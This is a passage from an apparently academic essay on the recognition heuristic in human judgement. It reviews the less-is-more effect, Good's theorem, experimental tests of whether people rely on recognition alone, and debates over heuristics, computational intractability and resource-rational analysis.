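If the eldest sister learned something about the cities as well as their names when she studied, her β might be .7 while the middle sister's is still .6. The eldest would then score 70% and the middle sister would still score 67.6%, so recognising fewer cities would no longer give more correct answers, even though α is higher than either sister's β.

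In *Recognition-based inference*, Pachur collected ten data sets on subjects such as hockey players, Swiss cities, islands and company profits. In all ten, the average α was higher than the average β, so the simple formula predicts a less-is-more effect in each. But when he plotted people's accuracy against the number of objects they recognised, only some of the curves turned down at the end. At the 2004 European football championship, the most accurate forecasters had heard of all or nearly all the teams.

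In nine of the ten sets, people who recognised more objects tended to have a higher β, though the correlations were modest, at most .38. To find out how much such correlations matter, Pachur simulated a learner with 100 objects, an average α of .8 and an average β of .7, and varied how strongly α and β were each correlated with the number of objects recognised. The correlation with β mattered far more than the one with α. When he used the correlations from the real data, the predicted effect shrank in all ten cases, by 4% to 92%. An α greater than β therefore does not guarantee the effect when α and β vary with the number of objects recognised.

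This seems to me the most serious limit on the effect, because it is easy to see why β should rise. Pachur's review also includes a study in which participants had to pick the richest person from a set of Britons, and did significantly better when they did not recognise everyone in the set. This suggests that α was higher than β, but because the study compares different questions answered by the same people, it leaves open whether they would have scored lower overall if they had recognised more names.

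### Mistakes of memory

The formula also assumes that a person recognises exactly the names she has come across. In practice, she will fail to recognise some of them, and some new names will seem familiar. The psychologist Timothy Pleskac combined the recognition heuristic with a standard model of such errors. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's summary, he found that the heuristic becomes less accurate as errors increase, and that a less-is-more effect is likely only when people are good at telling old names from new. When they are bad at it, more experience usually helps.

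Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, reached a different conclusion. In his model, a person recognises each name she has met with a fixed probability $h$. Let α and β now stand for the accuracy she would have with perfect memory, and leave aside names that seem familiar by mistake. When she has met only one of two names, she needs to remember one name for the rule to work, and otherwise she guesses. Her accuracy is

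$$h\alpha + (1-h)\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When she has met both, she can use her knowledge only if she remembers both. If she remembers just one, she picks it, but since which name she forgot is a matter of chance, she might as well have tossed a coin. Her accuracy is

$$h^2\beta + (1-h^2)\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Since $h^2$ is smaller than $h$, forgetting impairs knowledge more than it impairs recognition. Katsikopoulos gives an example where α and β are both .8, so recognising fewer objects would not help someone with perfect memory. He sets $h$ at .64, a figure from an experiment on memory for names, and assumes that 2% of new names seem familiar. Someone who has met 70 of 100 objects then scores 64%, and someone who has met all 100 scores 62%.

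Pleskac, by contrast, had concluded that α must still be greater than β, where both concern names a person has met. In Pleskac's model, but not in Katsikopoulos's, people become readier to call a name familiar as they gain experience and know that they have met most of the names. Someone who knows that she has met every name on the list can call them all familiar, so she never mistakes one for new. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how well people know the extent of their own experience. Katsikopoulos calls for new experiments to test such assumptions.

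He also questions Pachur's correlations. Researchers estimate α and β from the names people say they recognise, so memory errors distort the estimates, and the distortion depends on how many names people recognise. In his calculations, the estimates correlated with the number of recognised objects anywhere from about −.6 to above .8, even when the true values were constant. This is a good reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but the calculations assume that people forget at least a third of the names they have met. There is also still reason to expect β to rise with the number of recognised objects, because people who have heard of more hockey players tend to know more about hockey.

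Katsikopoulos and Pachur agree that the effect should usually be small. Katsikopoulos tried 800,000 combinations of values in his model, treating all of them as equally likely. Where recognising fewer objects was an advantage, it raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average. An effect that small is easy to miss, and some apparent failures to find it don't contradict the model. In one experiment, German students recognised all 11 German cities and on average 9.5 of 11 Italian ones. They scored 78% on the German cities and 76% on the Italian ones. The experimenter took this as evidence against the effect because α for the Italian cities was above β. But when Katsikopoulos put the students' own α and β into the formula, it also predicted a higher score for the German cities, 79% against 76%.

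### Does the effect contradict Good's theorem?

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of an optimal decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If the eldest sister's extra names were free information and she still scored lower, either the theorem or the example seems to be wrong.

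The proof is short. Suppose a person can look at some evidence $e$ before choosing an act $a$. Write $P(e)$ for the probability that she will see $e$, and $V(a \mid e)$ for the expected value of the act once she has seen it. Then

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,V(a \mid e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a V(a \mid e).$$

On the left she must choose one act whatever the evidence, while on the right she chooses the best act for each possible piece of evidence. She could still choose the same act every time, so the right side can't be smaller. The statistician L. J. Savage had explained that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

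Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* lists what the argument assumes: the information is free, the person is certain that she will choose the act with the highest expected value, her preferences stay the same, and she revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule.

The cab problem shows that relevant information can make someone less accurate if she misuses it. Since 85% of the cabs are Green, someone who hears no witness should say "Green" and will be right 85% of the time. Hearing a witness who is right 80% of the time does not change the best answer, because even when he says "Blue" the cab is more likely to be Green. Someone who simply believes the witness will be right only 80% of the time.

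The eldest sister's case is similar, but she has also lost evidence that the middle sister has. When the middle sister has heard of one city and not another, that is evidence about their sizes. The eldest sister recognises every city, so recognition doesn't help her distinguish between them. She therefore doesn't have all of the middle sister's information plus something extra, and the theorem doesn't apply to this comparison.

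Suppose instead that she had once known the same 50 names as the middle sister, and that she remembers which they were. She could then still choose the old name in each of the 2,500 pairs that contain one old and one new name, and be right 80% of the time. If her knowledge gives her 60% on the remaining 2,450 pairs, she scores 70.1% overall, which is better than either sister did before. She scored only 60% earlier because her rule was based on whether she recognises a name now, regardless of when or how she learned it.

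The same explanation fits the Munich study. The mistake comes from remembering a name but forgetting that it came only from the laboratory. A participant who remembered this could have treated the name as unfamiliar.

Good's theorem also concerns what a person expects according to her own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, for example because she is overconfident in her knowledge of German cities, extra information can lower her actual score even if she calculates perfectly.

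Wheeler argues that the principle has exceptions, some of them in games. In one example, two players each receive a payoff of 2 when neither knows the true state of the world. If one learns the state and the other knows that she has, the other plays differently, and the informed player gets at most 1.5. Wheeler also thinks the principle can fail for people whose uncertainty covers a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Neither exception is needed to explain the sisters' scores, because the size of Essen doesn't depend on what a student knows, and the scores make sense with ordinary probabilities.

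The less-is-more effect therefore gives no reason to think that ignorance beats the best use of fuller knowledge, but it does show that it matters what people can keep track of. If someone offers the middle sister a list of the other 50 names the night before the test, reading it will do her no harm as long as she remembers in the morning which names were new. If she expects to mix them up with the ones she already knew, and the list tells her nothing else about the cities, she would do better not to read it.

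## Whether people rely on recognition alone

In the example of the three sisters, the middle sister always chose the city she recognised when she had never heard of the other. It is easy to check whether real people usually do the same, because this only requires looking at their answers. Most of the dispute has been about whether they ignore everything else they know when they choose, as they must if they are actually following the recognition heuristic. Someone who weighs up all she knows about San Diego and then picks it over a city she has never heard of gives the answer the heuristic predicts without having used it.

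### Two early experiments

Goldstein and Gigerenzer began by testing the first claim on 22 students at the University of Chicago. The students judged every pair from the 25 or 30 largest German cities and marked on a list which cities they recognised. A student's accordance rate is the share of pairs in which she chose the recognised city, counting only pairs where she recognised exactly one. The rate averaged 90% and ranged from 73% to 100%. One student chose the recognised city in all 156 such pairs.

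To test the second claim, they taught 21 students a fact that could count against a city the students recognised. The students learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities have a team in the top football league, and that cities with a team are larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. They also learned the names of four well-known cities with a team and four without. They could consult their notes during the test, and a score above 80% gave them a chance of winning $15.

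The test included 16 critical pairs, each pairing a recognised city without a team with a city the student had probably never heard of. The unknown city might have a team, so a student relying only on the football lesson would choose it. After the researchers dropped the pairs in which they had misjudged what a student recognised, 296 choices remained. The students picked the recognised city in 273 of them (92%), and 12 of the 21 students did so every time.

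Goldstein and Gigerenzer took this as support for the view that people use recognition in a noncompensatory way, meaning that no other cue can outweigh it. But the football lesson gave students only weak evidence against the recognised city. Most of the 30 cities have no team, so the unknown city probably had none either, and it had only about a 56% chance of being larger, based on the figures the students received. For Chicago students, the recognised city was the larger one about 80% of the time. A student who weighed both cues could therefore also have chosen the recognised city. The critic Rüdiger Pohl argues more generally in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making* (2011) that people may consider contrary evidence and find it too weak to change their answer.

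### Why a high accordance rate proves little

A more basic problem with the first experiment is that students could have used further information and still chosen the city they recognised. Goldstein and Gigerenzer reasoned that such students would often have chosen the other city. But what people know about a city usually suggests that it is large, for example that it has an airport or a big university. Someone who tallies such facts has none to count for a city she has never heard of, so she will nearly always choose the one she knows. Hilbig (2010) points out in *Precise models deserve precise measures* that a person who never relies on recognition alone can still have an accordance rate of 100%.

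Guessing inflates the rate too. Pohl gives the example of someone who chooses the recognised object 70% of the time. If the other 30% of her choices were guesses, she probably chose the recognised object by guessing about as often, which leaves only 40% of her choices as possible uses of the heuristic. Guessing matters less when the rate is 90%, since the same calculation leaves 80%.

Hilbig measured the error by simulating people whose strategies he knew. The simulated people compared 20 objects in all 190 pairs, using recognition and one further cue. Users of the heuristic always chose the recognised object, while non-users chose it only if the further cue was positive for it. On average, the accordance rate overstated the share of users by 30 percentage points. In a population with almost no users, it overstated their share by 61 points.

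A better clue is whether people choose the recognised object less often when it is the wrong answer. Someone who relies on recognition alone can't tell when it is wrong, so they would choose it equally often either way. In an experiment that Hilbig and Pohl published in 2008, participants chose the recognised city 82% of the time when it was larger and 76% of the time when it was smaller, so they must sometimes have used something else. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that nobody knows what this was. It might have been knowledge of the populations themselves, in which case the heuristic was never supposed to apply.

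### Three challenges and the replies

Several psychologists looked for cases in which people would not follow recognition. In Oppenheimer's experiment, Stanford students compared real places with invented cities such as "Heingjing", and judged the real place to be larger less than half the time. This is weak evidence about the second claim, even apart from the missing reference class. One of the real places was Cupertino, which is close to Stanford, so the students may well have known that it was small. Some of them may also have inferred that "Heingjing" was large because the name sounds Chinese.

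Oppenheimer's result counts against the view that people choose whatever they recognise. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say they never held this view, because they expect people to use the heuristic only where recognition is a good guide. Hilbig and Richter object that the 2002 paper said the heuristic is useful only under that condition, not that people use it only then. They accept, however, that people stop relying on recognition when it is invalid.

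Ben Newell and David Shanks tested investment decisions about fictional companies. They made some names familiar by repeating them during the experiment. When the company with the familiar name was the better one 80% of the time, participants chose it 88% of the time. When it was the better one 65% of the time, they chose it 62% of the time. Participants could also buy further information, and according to *Recognition-based judgments and decisions* (Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch, 2011), they often did.

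Gigerenzer and Goldstein place this experiment outside the heuristic's domain, because the names became familiar in the laboratory and participants did not have to rely on memory. The second reason is better, because the experiment shows that people use other information when they can get it, but not what they do when they have only their memory. Pohl answers that the original researchers did not meet these conditions in their own experiments. The students in the football experiment could look at their notes, and the Munich residents had learned new city names in the laboratory.

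Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth came closer to a fair test. They taught German participants whether certain recognised American cities had an international airport. People in a pilot study had rated having such an airport the most valid of six cues. Participants chose the recognised city over an unrecognised one in 98% of cases when they had learned that it had an airport, in 95% when they had learned nothing about an airport, and in 82% when they had learned that it had none. Richter and Späth reported no evidence for a noncompensatory use of recognition.

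Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked for the data on each participant and drew the opposite conclusion. Even when the recognised city had no airport, most participants chose it in at least 31 of 32 judgements. The average was lower because a minority seemed to guess or follow some other strategy. The drop from 95% to 82% shows that the airport cue affected some people, but the individual data show that it rarely changed most people's answers.

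The majority may have ignored the airport cue, or they may have considered it and found that recognition outweighed it. We cannot tell which from their choices alone, since a weighted additive strategy that gives recognition a large enough weight would produce the same answers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that airports were more closely correlated with population than recognition was (.71 versus .56), so people who traded the two off should have chosen the unrecognised city almost every time, and no participant did. This argument holds only if participants knew how well each cue predicted population and knew nothing else in the recognised city's favour. It also leaves out the possibility that the unrecognised city has no airport either.

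Pachur and two colleagues ran a stronger test, using British cities, that set several cues against recognition. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report the results. In two of the experiments, participants knew three facts that each suggested the recognised city was small. Even so, 46% of participants in one experiment and 48% in the other chose it every time. In the first, average accordance with the recognition heuristic fell from 94% to 85%. The people who always chose the recognised city may still have given recognition an enormous weight rather than relying on it alone, but each contrary fact makes that less plausible. This seems the best evidence that many people let recognition alone decide.

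Other studies compare the heuristic with specific rival models. Julian Marewski and colleagues tested it in 2010 against five models that combine recognition with other cues, and none of the five predicted people's choices better. Andreas Glöckner and Arndt Bröder reached the opposite result. They showed participants facts about both cities on a screen and analysed choices, response times and confidence together. According to Pohl, a network model that processes all the cues at once best described 77.5% of their participants, and the recognition heuristic best described at most 7.5%. Hilbig attributes the conflict at least partly to the teams' choice of different rival models. The teams also gave people different information, and Glöckner and Bröder's participants again did not have to rely on memory.

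### Does the search of memory stop?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer originally held that people who recognize only one of two cities stop searching for information, but by 2011 they regarded this as an open question. People may instead think of other facts about the city but not use them. Both accounts predict the same choices, so researchers have turned to how long people take to choose.

Some of these results favour the heuristic. People choose the recognised object faster than the unrecognised one, as expected if recognition comes to mind first. But Hilbig and Pohl found that people also decide faster when they know more about the recognised city, which is odd if they never consult this knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that people recognise the names of large cities faster and also tend to know more about those cities, which could explain the difference even if people use only recognition.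 Decision times will not settle the question until someone specifies how long each step should take.

A brain-imaging experiment compared two kinds of question: whether participants had heard of Modena or Milan, and which of the two was larger. Questions about size also activated a region that earlier research had linked to evaluative judgements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein take this as a sign that people first check whether recognition is a good guide to the question and only then decide whether to follow it. This evidence is indirect, since the region may be active for other reasons.

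The extra step can also require people to search memory beyond recognition. To realise that Chernobyl is famous for an accident, a person has to recall something about it. Pohl argues that this reduces the theory to little more than the claim that people use recognition when they have nothing better. His objection is strong when the reason for doubt concerns a particular city, but weaker when it concerns the whole task. Someone judging how far Swiss cities are from Interlaken can decide once, at the start, that fame is no guide to distance, without recalling anything about each city.

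### A model that estimates reliance on recognition

Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl proposed the r-model to estimate how often people rely on recognition alone. The model is a processing tree, a diagram whose branches stand for the different ways a person could have arrived at an answer. Each branch has a probability, and researchers choose the probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave.

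The tree divides pairs into three kinds:

- **She recognises both objects.** She is right with probability β, the knowledge validity.
- **She recognises neither.** She guesses and is right with probability $g$.
- **She recognises one.** With probability $r$ she follows recognition and ignores everything else, so she is right with probability α, the recognition validity. With probability $1-r$ she decides in some other way and is right with probability β.

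In the last case, she may still end up choosing the recognised object. She does so if she answers correctly and the recognised object is larger, or if she answers wrongly and it is smaller. The accordance rate is therefore

$$r + (1-r)\,[\alpha\beta + (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)].$$

A student might recognise one city in each of 100 pairs, with α at .8 and β at .6, and rely on recognition alone in half of them.

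| How she decides | Recognised city is larger | Recognised city is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| By recognition alone (50 pairs) | chooses it in 40 of 40 | chooses it in 10 of 10 |
| In some other way (50 pairs) | chooses it in 24 of 40 | chooses it in 4 of 10 |

She chose the recognised city 78 times, although she used the heuristic only 50 times. A researcher who sees only her answers can still work out how often she used it. She would have chosen the recognised city in 56 pairs if she had never used the heuristic, and in all 100 if she had always used it. Her 78 is halfway between, so $r$ is .5.

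The model passed two checks. Estimated $r$ was substantially higher for participants told to use the heuristic than for those not given this instruction. In Hilbig's simulations, the estimates of $r$ were off by 2 to 8 percentage points on average, while accordance rates were off by about 30. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* also uses a processing tree, because counting choices of the recognised city can overstate use of the heuristic.

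Hilbig also applied the model to Glöckner and Bröder's data. Participants chose the recognised city 71% of the time, but $r$ was only .40. A different method, which used the facts shown on screen, classified about 36% of participants as using a noncompensatory strategy.

*The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use* (Castela, Kellen and colleagues, 2014) extended the tree and applied it to 16 earlier data sets on city sizes. Participants in these studies had said whether they knew anything about each city beyond its name. The table compares estimates of $r$ with accordance rates. Figures with "about" are calculated from the formula above, using average estimates for the 16 data sets, and an α of .8 and a β of .6 for the Chicago students.

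| Data | Accordance | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| First Chicago experiment | .90 | about .77 |
| American cities, with facts on screen | .71 | .40 |
| 16 data sets, recognised city known beyond its name | about .91 | .77 |
| 16 data sets, recognised city known only by name | about .80 | .57 |

The correction is large for the experiment that showed people facts on a screen. It is smaller where people drew on memory, and even the critics' measure suggests that people relied on recognition in more than half of these pairs.

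These estimates may still be too high. If everything a person knows favours the recognised city, she will never choose the other one, and the model will give her an $r$ of 1 even if she considered every fact. In the simulation where recognition and knowledge tended to favour the same city, the model overestimated use of the heuristic when few people used it, and its largest error was 18 percentage points. The model also doesn't specify what people do when they don't use the heuristic. Pachur questions such measures for this reason, and asks critics to produce a model that predicts choices better.

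### How sure people are that they recognise a name

In the lower half of the table, $r$ is higher for the cities people know more about, .77 against .57. This is puzzling, because $r$ should be the same in both rows if people ignored further knowledge, and lower for those cities if they used knowledge in place of recognition.

Erdfelder, Küpper-Tetzel and Mattern (2011), in *Threshold models of recognition and the recognition heuristic*, had proposed an account that would explain this. They suggest that a name can put a person in one of three memory states: she is certain she has come across it, certain she has not, or unsure. If she is unsure, she guesses when asked whether she recognises the name. Her choice between two cities depends on the difference between the memory states their names produce, rather than on whether she said "yes" or "no" to each name.

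The memory-state account predicts that a person will rely most on recognition when she is sure that she knows one name and sure that the other is new. If she is sure about only one of the names, she should rely on it less. If she is unsure about both and just happened to say that she recognized one, she should choose that one only about half the time. When people are never unsure, the account makes the same predictions as the recognition heuristic.

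A person who knows something about a city is more likely to be certain that she has heard of it, which would explain why $r$ is higher for such cities. Castela and colleagues tested two further predictions. The first was that recognition should be a better guide when the person knows more than the name. On average, its validity was .78 for these cities and .70 for merely recognised ones. The second was that when people recognise both cities but know more about one, they should tend to choose that one, whatever they know about it. Under the model, they did this in an estimated 47% of such pairs. Of the 16 data sets, 12 supported the full memory-state account, and three more fitted it except for the difference in validity. The last, in which people had to answer quickly, showed no difference in validity or $r$.

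This is good evidence against treating every recognised name alike, but weaker evidence that people ignore what they know. What people know about a recognised city usually favours choosing it, so someone who uses that knowledge will choose the city more often, and the model may count some of these choices as reliance on recognition alone. The higher $r$ could therefore reflect knowledge as well as certainty. Castela and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred memory states from what people reported, and call for a model that estimates the states directly.

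Erdfelder and his colleagues tried to separate memory states from people's answers about what they recognised. They showed 161 people 100 names of German stocks and asked which stock in each of 50 pairs they would invest in. They told half the participants that 60% of the names were well known, and the other half that 40% were. Both statements were true of the names each group saw. Among those who did the recognition task first, the first group said they knew 34% of the names and the second group 27%. Yet both groups chose the recognised stock at similar rates, between 75% and 79%, and picked the more successful stock equally often.

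Erdfelder and colleagues had predicted that this change would affect which names people said they recognised but not their investments. The result fits this prediction, but the test was weak because participants picked the better stock slightly less than half the time, so their success rate could hardly have shown a change in how much they relied on recognition. Another test uses response times. People who take longer to recognise a name are more likely to have been unsure of it, and several earlier experiments had found that they are less likely to choose it.

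Frosch, McCloy and colleagues (2014), in *Time to Decide*, suggest that people instead form a rough impression of each object's size and compare these impressions. They asked people to pick the largest or the smallest of several cities. People were quicker to find the largest when they recognised all the names, and quicker to find the smallest when they recognised none. The recognition heuristic doesn't predict this, since it gives no answer in either case. If people also form such impressions when they recognise only one city, recognition may work by making that city seem large, and other knowledge could add to the same impression.

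Castela concludes in *The Memory State Heuristic* that researchers must replace the heuristic as originally proposed with a more detailed account of memory. This is fair as a criticism of treating recognition as all-or-none. But it doesn't imply that people weigh all the cues, because someone could rely on her certainty that she knows a city's name and still ignore everything else about the city.

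### What the two camps agreed on

The journal *Judgment and Decision Making* published 21 articles on these questions in three special issues in 2010 and 2011. The guest editors, Marewski, Pohl and Oliver Vitouch, held different views and described the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a dispute. Each editor took responsibility for one part of the closing editorial, and they agreed to disagree where they could not compromise.

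Still, the two sides had moved closer. Neither claimed that everyone always uses the heuristic, and Vitouch thought researchers could show that most people almost always use it under the conditions Gigerenzer and Goldstein had set in 1996. The critics also measured substantial use, though much less than accordance rates had implied. Pohl thought everyone involved would welcome the theory's precision, which had made it testable. Several contributors from both sides wanted a model of how people decide when to use the heuristic.

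Vitouch argued that supporters should not reject unfavourable experiments for departing from the original conditions while accepting favourable ones that depart from them just as far, and that critics should help to fill gaps in the theory as well as point them out. He also noted that if people may use only their memory, the heuristic applies to few real situations other than quiz shows and exams for which they have prepared badly, because in most others they can look up the unfamiliar name.

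Pohl asked why, if the heuristic is an adaptation to the link between fame and size, some people follow it almost without exception while others, judging the same cities, follow it only occasionally. One possible answer is that people differ in how much effort they want to spend. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a consensus that the heuristic explains how some people behave in certain circumstances, especially when a task gives them a reason to save mental effort.

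## The argument that heuristics are approximations forced by limited computation

If some people rely on recognition to save mental effort, it is natural to see the recognition heuristic as a cheap substitute for a better method that takes more work. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, put this view plainly when they describe heuristics as "crude, but realizable, approximations of optimal behavior". The argument for it goes like this:

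- A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value.
- Finding that option often takes more computation than a human mind can manage.
- Someone with limited computing power must therefore use a cheaper procedure that comes close to the best answer.
- Heuristics are those cheaper procedures.

Whether this argument fits the recognition heuristic depends on what "comes close" means and on why it is hard to judge which of two cities is larger.

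### Starting from an ideal and removing steps

Goldstein and Gigerenzer distrust the argument because it starts from researchers' statistical tools. By their account, psychologists in the 1960s adopted Bayesian methods and the analysis of variance (a way of comparing the averages of several groups) for their research, and soon began to describe the mind as a faulty version of those tools. When Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people do not reason by Bayes's rule, they tentatively suggested that people misjudge the probabilities or combine them wrongly. In 1973 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people explain events by a naive analysis of variance, which he called "a poor replica of the scientific one". Goldstein and Gigerenzer would rather begin with something people do well, such as recognising names, and look for a rule that uses it.

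The objection is a fair warning about how researchers come up with theories. Someone who looks only for damaged versions of statistical methods is unlikely to think of a rule that relies on never having heard of a city. But a rule based on facts about memory may still give nearly the same answers as Bayes's rule. "Approximation" can mean that a person carries out a shortened version of the ideal calculation, or just that her answers are close to the ideal ones. The objection counts mainly against approximation in the first sense.

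Goldstein and Gigerenzer also keep the ideal as a measure of success. They judge the recognition heuristic by its share of correct answers, and in a quiz where every correct answer earns the same, a person maximises her expected payoff by always naming the city that is more likely to be larger. They reject the assumption that she must weigh all the evidence to do well by this measure. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called strategies that look at one criterion at a time "naively simple", but Goldstein and Gigerenzer point out that people compare numbers this way. The first digit is enough to show that 5,213 is larger than 4,988, and ignoring the later digits is not an approximation, because they could not change the answer.

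### Is the calculation too hard?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. If the number of steps doubles with every added item, the problem soon becomes infeasible. For example, storing a separate probability for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts requires 1,024 numbers, and 30 facts require more than a billion.

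*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) states that no tractable procedure can find the act with the highest expected value in every situation. In chess, for example, a player would have to consider about 10<sup>120</sup> continuations to be sure of the best move, according to *Beyond bounded rationality* (Lieder, 2018), which follows Simon here.

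So the claim about computation is true of rational choice in general, but comparing two cities is a small problem. With nine cues, a person using the weighted additive strategy has to do at most 18 multiplications and add up two lists of nine numbers. The full Bayesian calculation can be just as easy. If the cues are independent given which city is larger, each cue contributes a single number and she only has to add these up. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that some Bayesian calculations that are intractable in general become tractable when the pattern of dependence among the facts is sufficiently restricted.

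The quiz is hard for other reasons, mainly missing information. The American students whom Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested over the years recognised about a fifth of the 100 largest German cities. Someone who recognises 20 of the 100 knows both names in only 190 of the 4,950 pairs. In the other 96%, she has no facts to recall about at least one of the cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer compare this to the problem statisticians face when a table has missing values. Statisticians usually estimate those values, whereas a user of the recognition heuristic treats the gap itself as a clue.

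Retrieval is a further limit, because people recognise far more than they can recall. A student may recognise the name Essen and may once have known whether the city has a football team, but be unable to recall this during the quiz.

Learning what the cues mean in combination is a further problem. Each of the nine cues can favour one city, the other or neither, which gives 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible patterns. The 83 German cities make only 3,403 pairs, so most patterns never occur. Even someone who had studied every pair could not have learned from experience how often each pattern goes with the larger city. She would have to simplify, for example by assuming that the cues are independent.

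A faster brain might help with retrieval, but it would not supply missing facts or more cities to learn from. Missing information also does not by itself force anyone to approximate. A perfect Bayesian who has never heard of San Antonio still has to judge from what she knows, and her answer is the rational one given that evidence.

### When coming close is as hard as being right

For problems that really are intractable, the argument assumes that a procedure that needs less computation can come close to the best answer. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) show that this assumption is often false. One of their examples is the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of how people decide which beliefs to accept. If two beliefs fit together, a person should accept both or reject both, and if they conflict, she should accept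 one and reject the other. The best answer satisfies as many of these constraints as possible.

Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no fast procedure can always get within two beliefs of the best answer, or within any other fixed number. Suppose someone had a fast procedure that always produced an answer differing from the best one on at most two beliefs. With 30 beliefs there are about a billion possible answers, but only 466 lie within two changes of any given answer, counting the answer itself. She could count how many constraints each of the 466 satisfies and keep the one that satisfies the most, which would solve the problem exactly. But no fast method can do this for networks of every size unless P = NP.

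The proof concerns how many beliefs an answer gets wrong. It does not rule out a fast procedure that satisfies nearly as many constraints as the best answer but disagrees with it about many beliefs. Kwisthout and colleagues discuss a different problem, finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations, as a doctor might look for the most probable combination of diseases behind a patient's symptoms. For this problem, even finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is intractable in general.

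Settling for "good enough" doesn't guarantee an easier problem either. Suppose a party host has conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carl comes". Deciding whether any guest list meets all the conditions is intractable. As far as anyone knows, it remains so if the host only wants to be right more than half the time, or only wants a list that meets a set number of the conditions. Yet if every condition offers at most two alternatives, she can quickly find out for certain whether any list meets them all. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that aiming for the best solution is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem intractable. This is as much a problem for Simon's satisficing, and for Gigerenzer's claim that heuristics are feasible because they aim only at good enough results, as for the approximation view.

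One reply is that people only need a procedure that works in the cases they meet, not in every possible case. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this, but say that the theorist must then specify those cases and show that they are tractable. If the theorist can do both, the heuristic may be an exact solution to an easier problem. Others reply that people only behave as if they performed the ideal calculation, a defence that van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examine in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*. The difficulty remains, because whatever people actually do must still produce the same answers, or something close to them, in a reasonable time.

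This is a problem for a common explanation of why heuristics succeed, not for the recognition heuristic as a procedure, since checking whether one has heard of two names takes about as little computation as a judgement can. Limited computation may explain why a person uses such a simple procedure, but it can't explain why the procedure gives good answers. It gives good answers only if something about the task makes it easy.

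### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the approximation view a more exact form. Instead of comparing people with an ideal that nobody could reach, they ask which of the procedures a human brain can run is best after one subtracts the cost of running it. If $H$ is the set of those procedures, the resource-rational one is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of } h] \Big).$$

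The first term is the expected value of the judgement or decision the procedure leads to. The cost is what the person gives up by spending time and attention on this problem rather than on something else.

Suppose a quiz player who goes by recognition answers in one second and is right 80% of the time. If she also weighs everything else she knows, she takes five seconds and is right 82% of the time. Her time is worth half a cent per second. In this invented example, the best procedure depends on the prize.

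| Prize for a correct answer | Recognition alone | Weighing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 cents | 8.2 − 2.5 = 5.7 cents |
| 1 euro | 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 cents | 82 − 2.5 = 79.5 cents |
| 10 euros | 800 − 0.5 = 799.5 cents | 820 − 2.5 = 817.5 cents |

She should go by recognition if ten cents are at stake, even though this makes her slightly less accurate, but think harder if ten euros are. On this account, a heuristic can approximate the most accurate answer and also be exactly the right procedure for someone whose time has value. Lieder reports a similar result for choices between gambles, where take-the-best may be the best procedure when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the others.

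People do not seem to make this trade optimally. In some experiments, participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people take too long because they collect more evidence than the best balance of speed and accuracy requires. This is hard to explain if they are mainly trying to save effort. In a study of choices among several gambles, Lieder estimated that people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

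The approach can also fit many results after the fact. Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers to revise their assumptions about people's goals, procedures and costs when a model predicts badly. This is a sensible way to build a model, but a researcher who sees the player in the quiz example ignore what she knows could always suppose that her time is valuable enough to justify it. If her time were worth more than five cents per second, recognition alone would be best even for a ten-euro prize. A good fit is therefore convincing only if the researcher has measured the costs independently.

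### Who finds the best procedure?

To compare recognition with weighing everything, the quiz player would need to know how accurate each method is and how long it takes. Working this out also takes time. She could first calculate whether that time is worth spending, but this calculation would take time too, and so on without end. This is a sharper version of Simon's objection to economists who added the cost of search to the person's calculation.

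Lieder's answer draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed judging a whole program rather than each step of its reasoning. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better. A program can meet this standard without the machine proving that it does, or even representing the question. Similarly, a person could be using the best heuristic available to her without ever having compared it with another.

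This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain how people would come to have such a heuristic. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the problem for most decisions. Wild Norway rats are a plausible example. They prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath to food that is new to them, and in experiments by Galef they did so even when the other rat was ill. Goldstein and Gigerenzer think this kind of caution is innate, because a rat that had to learn it by trial and error might die of poisoning first. They don't say the same of judging city sizes, which didn't affect anyone's survival. If people have a good rule for judging populations, they must have learned it or adapted it from a more general tendency to rely on what is familiar.

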